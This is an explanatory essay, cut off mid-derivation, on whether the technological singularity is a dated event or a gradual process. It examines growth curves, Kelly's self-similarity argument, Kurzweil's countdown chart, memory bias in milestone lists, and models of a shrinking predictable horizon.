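# Is the Singularity a Single Event or an Extended Process? Exponential Growth and the Shrinking Predictable Horizon

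## What do people mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage when technology changes so fast, or so strangely, that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Some writers picture it as a moment, or a period short enough to date, that separates two kinds of history, while others picture a long acceleration in which no date is special.

In the single-event view, the singularity is a break at a particular date, while in the process view it is a long acceleration. People sometimes combine the two. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that "this is the moment", but also that the change was part of "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. Some of the confusion comes from the word's many meanings. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists 17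 of them, so two people who disagree about "the" singularity may have different things in mind.

### Where the word came from

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology, though the evidence is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to him, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam described this as a point beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue, without mentioning thinking machines.

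In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a function is undefined or badly behaved, and "essential" is also a technical term. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder gives the example of exp(−1/x) at x = 0. As x approaches 0 from the positive side, the function and all its derivatives go to zero, so measurements at that point don't reveal that the function goes to infinity on the other side. Hossenfelder thinks von Neumann meant this kind of failure of prediction. Her reading relies heavily on one adjective in a friend's recollection, but von Neumann and his friend both knew the technical meaning.

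In an older, related idea, prediction fails for a different reason. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny deviation decides the outcome. A boulder balanced on a ridge is an example, and nothing involved has to be fast or superhuman.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to be kept under control.

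Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the text of a talk better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded". Vinge recognized that his meaning differed from von Neumann's. He wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

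The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) then moved the emphasis back to speed. He based his argument on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology. He complained, in a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that people intuitively assume "the current rate of progress will continue for future periods". Kurzweil and Vinge both expected superhuman machines, but Kurzweil predicted them by extrapolating the exponential trend, which he expected to continue after they arrived.

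### Three claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to pin the idea down. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes inviting 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on an email list. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three separate things:

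1. Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast, so that a chart of it looks nearly vertical.
2. Superintelligence: someone creates minds that far surpass human ones.
3. Unpredictability: people living before the change cannot know what comes after it.

A person can easily accept one of these and reject another. Nanotechnology in the strong sense, for example, means machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. Bostrom expected that if it arrived without superintelligence, progress would be very fast by the standards of the day, but human engineers would still need years to design things for the machines to make. Neither Bostrom nor Vinge would have called that a singularity.

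Bostrom also doubted that superintelligence would bring unpredictability. He thought one could predict with some confidence that superintelligent machines would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. He argued that because people would build the machines, they could influence what the machines valued, and that anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about the world that followed. He objected that if nothing could be known about life after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what any action now would lead to.

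Alexander Chislenko, another of the commenters, held nearly the opposite combination of views, seeing the singularity as a process but still one that involved unpredictability. He had stopped believing in a single point at which development would break or run away. But he thought civilisation had already become too complex for anyone to have a working model of it. In his view, most people had therefore already passed the point of unpredictability, without any superhuman machine.

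In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. A vertical growth curve was "just a plausible side effect". Hanson, who had wanted a more precise claim to criticize, concluded that Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Hanson may be right, but even this modest definition matters to the dispute over whether the singularity is an event or a process. If the singularity is the arrival of a new kind of mind, showing that the curve of technology has no special point does not rule it out. That argument only counts against definitions based on the curve.

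Vinge's definition also leaves open whether the arrival would be sudden. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would last years and whose beginning and end might even be "a matter of debate". He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. So the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity" was willing to apply it to something with no agreed date, although he thought a hard takeoff plausible, even likely.

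*Three Major Singularity Schools* (MIRI, 2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, sorts the field differently, by author, into Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. It adds to Bostrom's list the observation that each school has a mild claim and a strong one. The mild claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman machines cannot also hold that the future beyond that arrival is unknowable, or that the machines will send the curve abruptly upward.

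The more recent *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Someone who holds the process view can accept the choice of quantity and the acceleration, but denies the discontinuity.

Bostrom mostly abandoned the word "singularity". In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, he sets aside "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric" and discusses machines instead.

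### The black hole

Most popular accounts explain the singularity by comparing it to a black hole, which forms when a massive enough star collapses and its gravity becomes too strong for light to escape. In the standard theory, a black hole's singularity is the point at its centre, where the curvature of space becomes infinite and the equations no longer work. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre. Nothing that crosses it can come back, and nobody outside can see past it.

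Writers often confuse a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. Stewart Brand, in *The Singularity* (1999), first describes both correctly and quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". A page later, he places the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text on AI, confuses them in a single sentence, describing an event horizon "beyond which the predictive power of physics at the gravitational singularity breaks down".

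Hossenfelder objects that prediction breaks down at the centre of a black hole, not at its horizon. A traveller falling through the horizon would notice nothing special until they tried to leave. The breakdown at the centre is the same for every observer, and most physicists expect a better theory to remove it.

The two halves of the metaphor favour different answers. If the coming change is like the centre, the rules themselves fail at some point, and everyone who reaches that point finds the same thing. The barrier exists for people looking from outside if the change is like the horizon, and those who live through the crossing may notice nothing unusual. Vinge mainly meant the centre, "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over, but he said he had also hoped to convey a "prediction horizon".

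The central disagreement in the 1998 email debate was whether the singularity would ever arrive. Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is only the limit of what a person can foresee. As people become more intelligent, they can imagine more, so the limit recedes and "will NEVER be reached." Lorrey called this an event horizon, but it behaves like the horizon at sea, which retreats as the ship advances. In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), den Otter answered that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it will be "a real event at a certain (fixed) point in time".

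Three days later, in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), Vinge accepted part of Lorrey's argument, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he was not sure that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He acknowledged that "horizon" has the advantage of implying ongoing change.

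### Three ways to grow

People disagree about how fast machines would improve once they could improve themselves. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that some expect this self-improvement to continue forever, some expect it to reach infinity after a finite time, and others expect it to die out far above the human level. These answers correspond roughly to three standard curves, which people also use to describe the whole history of technology.

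Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every equal period. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, put it another way, as growth in proportion to the size already reached. The time such a quantity takes to become twice as large, its doubling time, never changes. Bostrom's examples were scientific knowledge, with a doubling time of 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and the speed of computer processors, with one of about 18 months. A doubling time of ten years, which is about 7.2 percent a year, gives these numbers:

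| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The sizes soon become enormous but never infinite, and each step has the same form as the one before. The writer Kevin Kelly used that sameness to argue that the singularity is an extended process.

Under hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and it shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. In this table the size in any year is 100 divided by the number of years left until year 100:

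| Year | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Years to next doubling | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

At year 100, the end date, the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can follow the formula all the way to that date, so the formula must stop being true by then at the latest. Growth of this general kind does not require exotic assumptions. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity, ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed economics, and found that even small increasing returns (where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output) tend to produce radical growth.

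Of the three curves, only the hyperbolic one has a singularity in the mathematical sense, which causes confusion. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to a function that has "shot off toward infinity" and then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend, but an exponential stays finite at every date. Vinge said the implication of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness, because he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

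The S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Here it has a ceiling of 100, with an exponential that doubles every ten years set below it for comparison:

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

For the first twenty years, the two curves are hard to tell apart if the measurements are even slightly noisy. By year 60 the difference is plain. The S-curve climbs fastest at about year 66, when it is halfway to its ceiling, and from then on each year adds less than the one before. Anders Sandberg included this halfway point, under the name "Inflexion Point", in an early list of the things people call a singularity. It is an odd thing to call a singularity, because the curve is smooth and well defined there and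 progress slows afterwards.

On an ordinary chart, all three curves can look like a flat stretch followed by a steep climb. They look different when the vertical axis uses a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 16 to 32. With time still on an ordinary scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Hyperbolic growth still bends upward, ever more steeply toward its end date, and the S-curve starts almost straight and then flattens out.

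### The predictable horizon

These curves measure amounts of things such as computing power, economic output and scientific papers, not how well people can predict the future. Describing what worried Ulam and Vinge requires another quantity, the predictable horizon, which is how many years ahead an informed person can foresee the main features of life or technology. In an early remark that Danaylov includes among the seventeen definitions, Vinge said that extrapolation fails beyond about a century, which would mean a predictable horizon of about 100 years.

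The single-event view and the process view differ on how the predictable horizon changes over time. If nothing beyond the year 2100 could be forecast, someone in 2000 could see at most 100 years ahead, someone in 2050 at most 50, and someone in 2099 only one. The horizon would shrink by a year every year, and the limit would be the same date for everyone. On the process view, the limit moves forward as time passes. It may get closer as change speeds up, so that people in one century can see 80 years ahead and people in a later one only 20, but the date 20 years away is not a special one, and nothing in particular has to happen when they reach it.

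## Why does an exponential curve look the same from every date on it?

The process view usually rests on a fact about exponential curves. Kelly gave the best-known version of the argument in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He reposted it in 2026 with a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always appear to be about to happen. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

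1. Technology grows exponentially, and has done so for a very long time.
2. An exponential curve has the same shape from every date on it, once the viewer adjusts the vertical scale to the level of that date.
3. People think a singularity is near because of that shape. The curve looks almost flat behind them and almost vertical ahead.
4. People at every date therefore see the same signs of a singularity, so the signs cannot pick out one date.
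5. Nothing else picks out a date either.
6. So the singularity is not an event with a date.

Kelly's conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing except the curve could pick out a date, though he never quite states it. Anyone who shares Vinge's definition of the singularity would reject that assumption. The claim about the curve's shape is mathematically true, but whether technology has really grown exponentially is a historical question.

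In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that to people living through it, technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. His evidence was mostly that people quickly get used to advances. They are amazed that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He also asked readers to compare how a forecast of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

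### The proof

Write the level of technology after t years as f(t) = e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Now stand at any date T and ask how many times larger the level will be t years later:

f(T + t) / f(T) = e^(g(T + t)) / e^(gT) = e^(gt)

Because T cancels out, anyone who measures technology relative to its level at their own date will draw the same curve, whatever the date. This also holds for negative t, so the past looks the same from every date too. This property is called self-similarity.

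If a quantity doubles every two years, in ten years it will be 32 times today's level, and ten years ago it was 1/32 of today's, or about 3 percent. Counting today's level as one unit, the last decade added slightly less than one unit and the next will add 31. On a chart tall enough to show the next ten years, everything up to today fits in the bottom 3 percent. These proportions are the same from any other year, so the curve always looks "vertical" ahead and "flat" behind, as Altman puts it.

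Changing an exponential curve's growth rate changes its timescale but not its shape. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten compared a bank account earning 1 percent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, with computing capacity, which had doubled about every 18 months. Stretching the second curve's time axis by a factor of about 47 makes it match the first. Felten argued that exponential growth is too common to be a sign of anything strange, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity.

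Kevin Kenny, one of Felten's readers, suggested that ratios are the right thing to look at because people mostly notice proportional change. Everyone in an office would notice a punched-card machine making a ledger entry in a hundredth of a second when a clerk might take a minute, but nobody would notice another hundred operations a second on a computer that already does billions. If he's right, the ratio in the proof is close to what people experience.

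The proof also works in reverse, showing that no other curve looks the same from every date, however fast it climbs. Suppose that t years of growth multiply the level by the same factor, h(t), whatever the starting date. Growing for s years and then for t years gives the same result as growing for s + t years, so h(s + t) = h(s) × h(t). The only continuous curves that satisfy this are exponentials (counting no growth as a growth rate of zero). On the hyperbolic curve described earlier, the size is 100 divided by the years left until year 100. Ten years of growth multiply it by 1.11 from year 0, 1.25 from year 50 and 2 from year 80, so someone living on that curve could work out the date from the growth rate alone.

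Some of the people who invoke the smooth exponential also describe growth that doesn't fit it. Altman also wrote that if AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". The percentage growth rate would then have changed, so the curve would no longer be a single exponential, and the years of the change would stand out on it. Kurzweil claims in his book that information technology shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A curve like that never reaches infinity, but its doubling time keeps shrinking, so it does not look the same from every date. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run.

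### The knee

The formula for exponential growth contains no stage at which the trend becomes noticeable. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, called this stage the "knee of the curve" and wrote that technology was beginning to reach it, with explosive growth to follow shortly after. On an ordinary chart, the knee is roughly where the curve lifts off the bottom axis, and its position depends on the range of the vertical axis.

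Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and suppose the eye first notices the curve when it reaches 5 percent of the chart's height. The knee then appears at these times:

| Top of the chart | Level at the knee | Time of the knee |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 11 years |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 31 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 51 years |

Each time the vertical scale grows a thousandfold, the knee moves about 20 years to the right, because a thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024) and ten doublings take 20 years. Someone who notices the curve at 1 percent or 10 percent of the height would put each knee at a different date, but the knees would still be about 20 years apart.

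Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, illustrated the same point in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) by drawing one exponential four times with different vertical scales. The apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He concluded that Kurzweil's knee is just a level that observers agree to call high.

A level like that can still matter if something outside the curve sets it. Kurzweil tells a story about a lake where the lily pads keep doubling. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. The size of the lake determines the date of the disaster, which would have come later in a bigger lake.

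Philip Winston's post "The Singularity is Always Steep" redraws an exponential chart as time passes. Kelly liked the charts so much that he combined them into one picture and added it to his essay. The first chart ends 30 years in the future, where the curve is almost vertical and the singularity seems to be. Winston then extended the curve by ten years. The point that had looked vertical now lies on the flat part, and a new vertical stretch appears at the right-hand edge. He extended the curve by ten years twice more, with the same result. With a two-year doubling time, each extension would make the chart 32 times taller, so the old peak would drop to about 3 percent of the height. In the last chart he switched to a log scale, and the curve became a straight line on which no point stands out.

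Kelly concluded that every point on an exponential curve is a singularity, and that the word is therefore meaningless. That seems right if a singularity is a place where the curve looks vertical, but Vinge made clear in his 1998 replies that he never meant that.

### The countdown chart

Kelly's essay also relies on another kind of chart, which the proof doesn't cover. In his book, Kurzweil plotted the great events of biological and technological history under the title "Countdown to Singularity". On log scales, the horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. Kurzweil took the line as evidence of one continuous acceleration, with technology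 carrying on from biology.

Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, noticed in September 2005 that the line on the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended it to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but he wanted to know why the singularity was still 40 years away when the chart implied it was imminent.

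Kelly thought the problem went deeper. The chart would have put the singularity in the present at almost any time in history, he argued. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have suggested that the singularity was happening right then. (Franklin died in 1790, but any other curious person would do.)

An invented list shows how this could happen. Suppose somebody lists eleven great events, which happened 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 years before the day of writing:

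| Years before the list | Years to the next event | Date, if written in 2000 | Date, if written in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 976 | 776 |
| 512 | 256 | 1488 | 1288 |
| 256 | 128 | 1744 | 1544 |
| 128 | 64 | 1872 | 1672 |
| 64 | 32 | 1936 | 1736 |
| 32 | 16 | 1968 | 1768 |
| 16 | 8 | 1984 | 1784 |
| 8 | 4 | 1992 | 1792 |
| 4 | 2 | 1996 | 1796 |
| 2 | 1 | 1998 | 1798 |
| 1 | – | 1999 | 1799 |

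Every gap is half the age of the event before it. Halving the age therefore halves the gap, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the line continues to the right, there should be another event six months ago, another three months ago, and so on without end, all before today. The writers in 2000 and 1800 share no dates, but their charts are identical, and each writer seems to be living at the moment when the events converge.

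Kelly treats this as another case of exponential growth looking the same from every point, but I think he conflates two things.

An exponential is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. If the gap between events is always half the time left, events come twice as often each time the remaining time halves. This is hyperbolic growth, which has an end date. The end date on the countdown chart is always today because ages are measured back from today. So the self-similarity of exponentials cannot explain why Franklin's chart would have looked like Kurzweil's. For the charts to match, Franklin would have had to choose events that crowded towards 1800.

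### How memory could draw the line

He might have done so for the fairly ordinary reason that people lose interest in events as they recede, as a blog post called *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) points out. Someone living in 1600 could have named as many earth-shattering events from the previous hundred years as someone today could name from the twentieth century. A modern list maker reduces the earlier ones to "the Reformation" but gives separate entries to radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the Internet and the human genome.

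The post then shows that this habit is enough to produce Kurzweil's line. People who want to fit the distant past and last week on one timeline often use a log scale, with equal spaces for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. If they spread their events evenly along it, each event is k times as old as the next, where k is a fixed number. The gap after an event is then always the same share of its age, 1 − 1/k, which is half when k is 2 and two-thirds when k is 3. This constant share produces a straight line on the countdown chart, even if great events really happened at a steady rate.

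The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had a similar suspicion about his own list. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128, and writing at 64, and the halving continued down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10 percent. He also advised readers to take the list with a grain of salt, because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked out the patterns that suited him.

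He also imagined a historian in 1525 making the same mistake. Western printing dated from about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the next gaps were 12 years, 6 years and so on, history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies may give equal memory to periods that double in length as they go further back, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much memory as the one from four to eight.

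Kurzweil expected critics to say that the straight line depended on his own choice of events. He denied this and plotted fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all of which showed the same acceleration. But Modis, who had collected the lists, later said that they were weaker evidence than they looked. He had supplied the dates for one list and guessed another himself, and the rest had heavily influenced both. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others. Schmidhuber's more basic objection is that the historians behind the lists are all contemporaries. Adding more historians averages out personal quirks, but it can't remove a bias that comes from living at the same time.

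### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Drum by email in 2005 and Kelly in an essay the next year. In the essay, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic. An axis that counts years before the present runs 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on. It never reaches zero, so it can't show the future. To make a forecast, one should plot the dates on a linear axis and only the gaps between events on a log scale, then check that nothing will stop the trend. Kurzweil said the countdown chart showed only that change had sped up in the past.

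Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum extended the line over 30 years that had already happened. If the line describes history, it should describe those years too, and nobody in 2005 was living through a new paradigm every week. Kurzweil doesn't explain in his reply why the line fails for that period.

The two men mostly agreed on the larger question. Kurzweil accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which involves no infinite quantity, so he considered arguments about infinity irrelevant. He had already written in his book that, mathematically, there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", although people without enhanced brains would experience one. But he did not accept that every date is equally important, because he thought smooth growth transforms the world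 once it reaches a high enough level.

When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that in a phase transition, as when water freezes, the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, and that the change is abrupt whatever axes are chosen. A reply that appears to be Kelly's agreed, admitted confusing such a transition with an intelligence explosion, and said that a transition could come "any day now". Agreeing to this means giving up the claim that nothing except the curve can pick out a date, and the essay's conclusion depends on that claim.

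### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who models long-run history, took the countdown data more literally than Kurzweil did. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used 27 milestones from Modis, running from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 1/100 of a milestone a year, and looked for the end date that gave the best fit. The result was very simple:

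milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone a century in 1829, with 200 years left, and about one every thousand years in the year 29, with 2,000 years left. Each gap is about half the time left, as in the list of 1, 2, 4 and so on, but the time is counted to 2029 rather than to the day of writing. Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential when it was hyperbolic, and had printed a textbook hyperbola a few pages later without noticing the resemblance.

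The formula also solves Drum's puzzle. If the gaps depend on the time left until 2029, then in 2005, with 24 years left, the expected gap was 24 divided by 2.054, or nearly 12 years. Drum got a week because he measured from the present instead of from 2029.

If Korotayev's fit describes something real, the data would contain a special date, which would be a serious problem for the process view. He found support in a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked without knowing of Modis and had used none of the same sources. Panov's list gave an almost identical formula, with an end date of 2027, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to one person's choice of events. But Modis and Panov published within about a year of each other. If people generally remember the past on a log scale, two people writing at about the same time should get nearly the same end date, even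 from different sources.

The fit is also less impressive than the R² of 0.999 that Korotayev reports (1 would be perfect) makes it sound, because most of the milestones barely constrain the end date. Agriculture began about 11,000 years ago, so moving the end date from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between the two by less than 1 percent. Nineteen of the 27 milestones are at least that old. The end date therefore depends on the last eight, and on where their compiler decided that one great event stopped and the next began.

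Korotayev reads the end date as an inflection point, after which the long acceleration gives way to slower change, and he doesn't expect anything to become infinite. In an interview with IQ.HSE he said that, on the evidence, one such turning point had already come in 2018. He expected another wave of acceleration from about 2030, with its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years.

### Telling a real date from an effect of memory

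The two explanations predict different patterns in lists from other centuries. If memory causes the crowding, lists written in 1600 should converge around 1600, and lists written in 1800 around 1800. If history is approaching a fixed date, earlier writers should have seen much less crowding near their own time, and their lists should converge on the same date as ours.

Modis's milestones allow half of this test. The table takes the dates that Korotayev used and gives each gap as a share of the milestone's age, first as seen from 2000 and then as seen from 1800:

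| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Share of age, from 2000 | Share of age, from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% | 93% |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | 125 | 56% | 500% |

Measured from 2000, the share stays near one half, which gives the straight line. Measured from 1800, it climbs steeply, so the line bends and the events do not converge on 1800. Kelly is therefore wrong about Franklin if we use this list. He could still be right if Franklin's own list would have been full of eighteenth-century events that modern historians have since merged or forgotten. But neither Kelly nor Schmidhuber produces a real list from an earlier century, and the historian of 1525 is imaginary.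 A collection of real lists from earlier centuries would be the best evidence in this dispute.

The other test is to wait and see whether the next milestones arrive when predicted. A fixed end date implies particular dates for them, and those dates don't depend on when someone is writing. Starting from the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, Korotayev's formula puts the following milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

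In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) assumed that all great milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then a constant divided by the gap, so his complexity curve is calculated entirely from the gaps, and any bias in the choice of events directly affects it. He fitted two curves. On the exponential one, the gaps after 1995 would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Each is a little under half the one before, so the whole series adds up to only about 25 years. The trend is exponential when plotted against the number of milestones, but in calendar time it ends around 2020. On the S-curve, the rate of change had already peaked around 1990, and the next milestone would take 38 years, until 2033.

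In an update twenty years later, Modis noted that none of the milestones the exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His newest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), runs from the domestication of fire to AI. Its only entry after the Internet is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which he dates to 2023, 15 years later than the exponential forecast and 10 years earlier than the S-curve forecast. His new S-curve puts AI near the peak and the next cluster of milestones around 2050.

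On Modis's count, Korotayev's formula has also missed, since it predicted three or four milestones and there has been only one. But the count depends heavily on judgment. Dividing the recent history of AI into several breakthroughs could make the formula fit, while a historian in 2300 might well merge AI and the Internet into one milestone. The last gap on any list is the least certain, because nobody can yet tell which recent events will still seem important later.

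The milestones have another weakness, which suggests an effect of memory. Modis combined 302 dates from thirteen lists by sorting them into periods that get longer further back in time, each chosen to contain one cluster of events. Using one milestone per period more or less automatically produces gaps roughly in proportion to age. He says the clusters were already visible in the raw dates, which may be true. But for the twentieth century he relied on his own list, because only one of the other twelve covered it and he considered its dates for those years unreliable. The data needed to distinguish between a fixed date, an S-curve and an effect of memory therefore depend largely on his own choice of events.

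Even if the milestones really are accelerating, that does not have to mean there is a law of ever-growing complexity. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), from the same blog as the post on memory, found that over the last two thousand years the number of milestones per century had kept pace with the number of people alive. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the same milestones can also fit either the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. Modis preferred the S-curve, giving it a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 for the exponential, but he admitted in 2006 that the uncertainties were too great to take such fits seriously.

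## Does exponential growth make the predictable horizon shrink?

People who hold the process view usually say both that technology's curve has the same shape from every date and that people see less and less far ahead along it. *Technology is moving so fast that we can no longer reliably predict*, a 1990s column in The Independent, makes the second claim. It says that for much of history people could make good guesses about life 100 years ahead, but that now nobody can reliably see even a few years ahead. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the curve ahead looks the same from 1700 and from 2000, someone in 2000 should be able to see just as far along it.

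Whether the two claims conflict depends on how one measures change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so people would see "a century of progress–at today's rate–in only 25 calendar years". (Steady doubling would make it 30 years, but he thought the doubling was speeding up.) Suppose the rate does double steadily. At the 2001 rate, a century's worth of progress takes 30 years starting from 2001, 22 starting from 2011 and less than 15 starting from 2021. If each writer instead uses the rate of their own day, it takes 30 years from any date, so someone in 2021 could make the same forecast.

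Each meaning of "today" leads to a formula for the predictable horizon if we assume that foresight fails once the world has changed enough. Neither Kurzweil nor the columnist derives such a formula.

### A fixed amount of change

Suppose foresight fails once technology has risen by a fixed amount, D, above its present level. With f(t) = e^(gt) as before, the horizon h is the time it takes to add D:

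f(t) × e^(gh) − f(t) = D

Solving for h gives:

h = (1/g) ln(1 + D/f(t))

As the level f(t) rises, D becomes a smaller fraction of it, so the horizon shrinks. The horizon never reaches zero because D/f(t) never does.

Suppose the level is 1 and the horizon is 100 years in 1700, and the level doubles every 35 years (about 2 percent growth a year). A century of growth raises the level from 1 to 7.25, so D is 6.25.

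| Year | Level of technology | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1800 | 7.25 | 31 years |
| 1900 | 52.5 | 6 years |
| 2000 | 380 | 10 months |
| 2026 | 637 | 6 months |

Once the horizon is much shorter than the doubling time, it halves about every 35 years, because a world at twice the level grows by the same amount in half the time. The columnist's story is roughly right, though the horizon shrinks faster than he thought.

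But this measure weakens Kelly's argument that no date stands out. D is a level set independently of the curve, like the size of the lake in Kurzweil's lily-pad story, and the curve reaches it around 1793. Long before then, the level of technology was so low that nearly all of D still lay ahead. Someone in 1500 and someone in 1600 could both have foreseen technology only up to the early 1790s. The horizon therefore shrank by almost a year every year, as the single-event view predicts. The limit of foresight started to move forward with the observer only later.

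### A fixed multiple

Now suppose that foresight fails once technology has reached a fixed multiple, R, of its present level. The condition is e^(gh) = R, so:

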